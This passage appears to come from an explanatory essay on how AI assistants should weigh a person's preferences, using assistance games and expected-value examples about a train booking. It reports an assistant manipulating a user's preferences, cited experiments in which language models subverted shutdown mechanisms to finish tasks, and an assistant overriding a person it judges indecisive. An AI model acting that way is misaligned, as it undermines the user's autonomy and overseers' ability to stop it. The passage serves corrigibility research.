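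An assistant could also close the gap by persuading her that the meeting doesn't matter. Kanwal and Tran wouldn't want this. In their example, someone works to support their family but works so much that the family suffers, and the remedy is to change the goal so that it serves the deeper commitment again. But the formula measures only the amount of disagreement, so it would give the same result if the person stopped caring about the family instead.

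The limit on influence is meant to prevent such persuasion. It compares her preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the assistant, and caps both the total difference and the change at each step. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, along with how to identify the layers and how much conflict to allow. They suggest the right comparison in education may be with a human tutor, and point out that leaving people alone is a poor standard for someone with an addiction. They also think simpler methods may be enough for systems with little lasting influence, which would include most ticketing services.

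### Whether uncertainty is enough

A defender of utility can reply that a utility function over complete futures can cover all of this, including whether anyone manipulated the neuroscientist. The assistant doesn't know this function, so it should consider many possibilities, such as that she wants the early train for its own sake, wants it only for the meeting, or would rather not go. It can weigh these and ask her when the answer is worth the interruption, so it doesn't need a rule about levels.

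In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced, the assistant shares the person's utility function but has to learn it from their behaviour. It can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide.

Suppose booking the 6:10 as she asked has a value of 0. Switching to the 11:10 has a 60 percent chance of suiting her, an outcome worth 10, and a 40 percent chance of spoiling something, an outcome worth −10. If the assistant switches without asking, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it asks, and she agrees only when the change suits her, the expected value is 6. The assistant therefore has a reason to leave the decision to her, even though it thinks the later train is probably better.

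The assistant has less reason to ask if she sometimes answers wrongly. If she gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, asking is worth 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. If her answers are no better than a coin toss, asking is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so the assistant should switch without asking. It should also switch without asking if she is right 90 percent of the time but it is 99 percent sure that the later train suits her, because switching is then worth 9.8 and asking 8.9.

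Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, support part of the reply. They prove that the assistant will always defer to a fully rational person, and that it must represent its own uncertainty to remain under the supervision of a person of limited rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that uncertainty about the utility function may prevent some of the dangers they describe. But Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe assistant needs two things besides uncertainty.

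Benavoli and colleagues give instructions to shut down strict priority, ranking them so that no amount of benefit in a lower rank can outweigh them. Suppose the neuroscientist says "Stop, don't book anything." An ordinary utility function might count disobedience as −100, and an assistant that expected a benefit of 120 from the booking would then go ahead. Here the assistant should serve the act she asks for, however well it understands her plans. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

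The other is the ability to represent options that a person can't compare. Suppose the assistant makes the neuroscientist choose between her daughter's concert and an evening on the application. If she has no ranking, she may pick the concert in March and the application in April. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose in this way will look not fully rational to the assistant. By the calculation above, an assistant that thinks she answers at random has a reason to stop asking her, so it would take over the decision because she hadn't made up her mind.

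Adding more possible utility functions doesn't remove this problem if every one of them ranks the concert against the application. Being uncertain about which function is right makes sense if the person has a ranking the assistant hasn't discovered, and asking more questions will help find it. If she has no ranking, her answer may create one, and the wording of the question may affect which one. The assistant would do better to tell her when the concert starts and how much of the application is left, then wait for her to decide.
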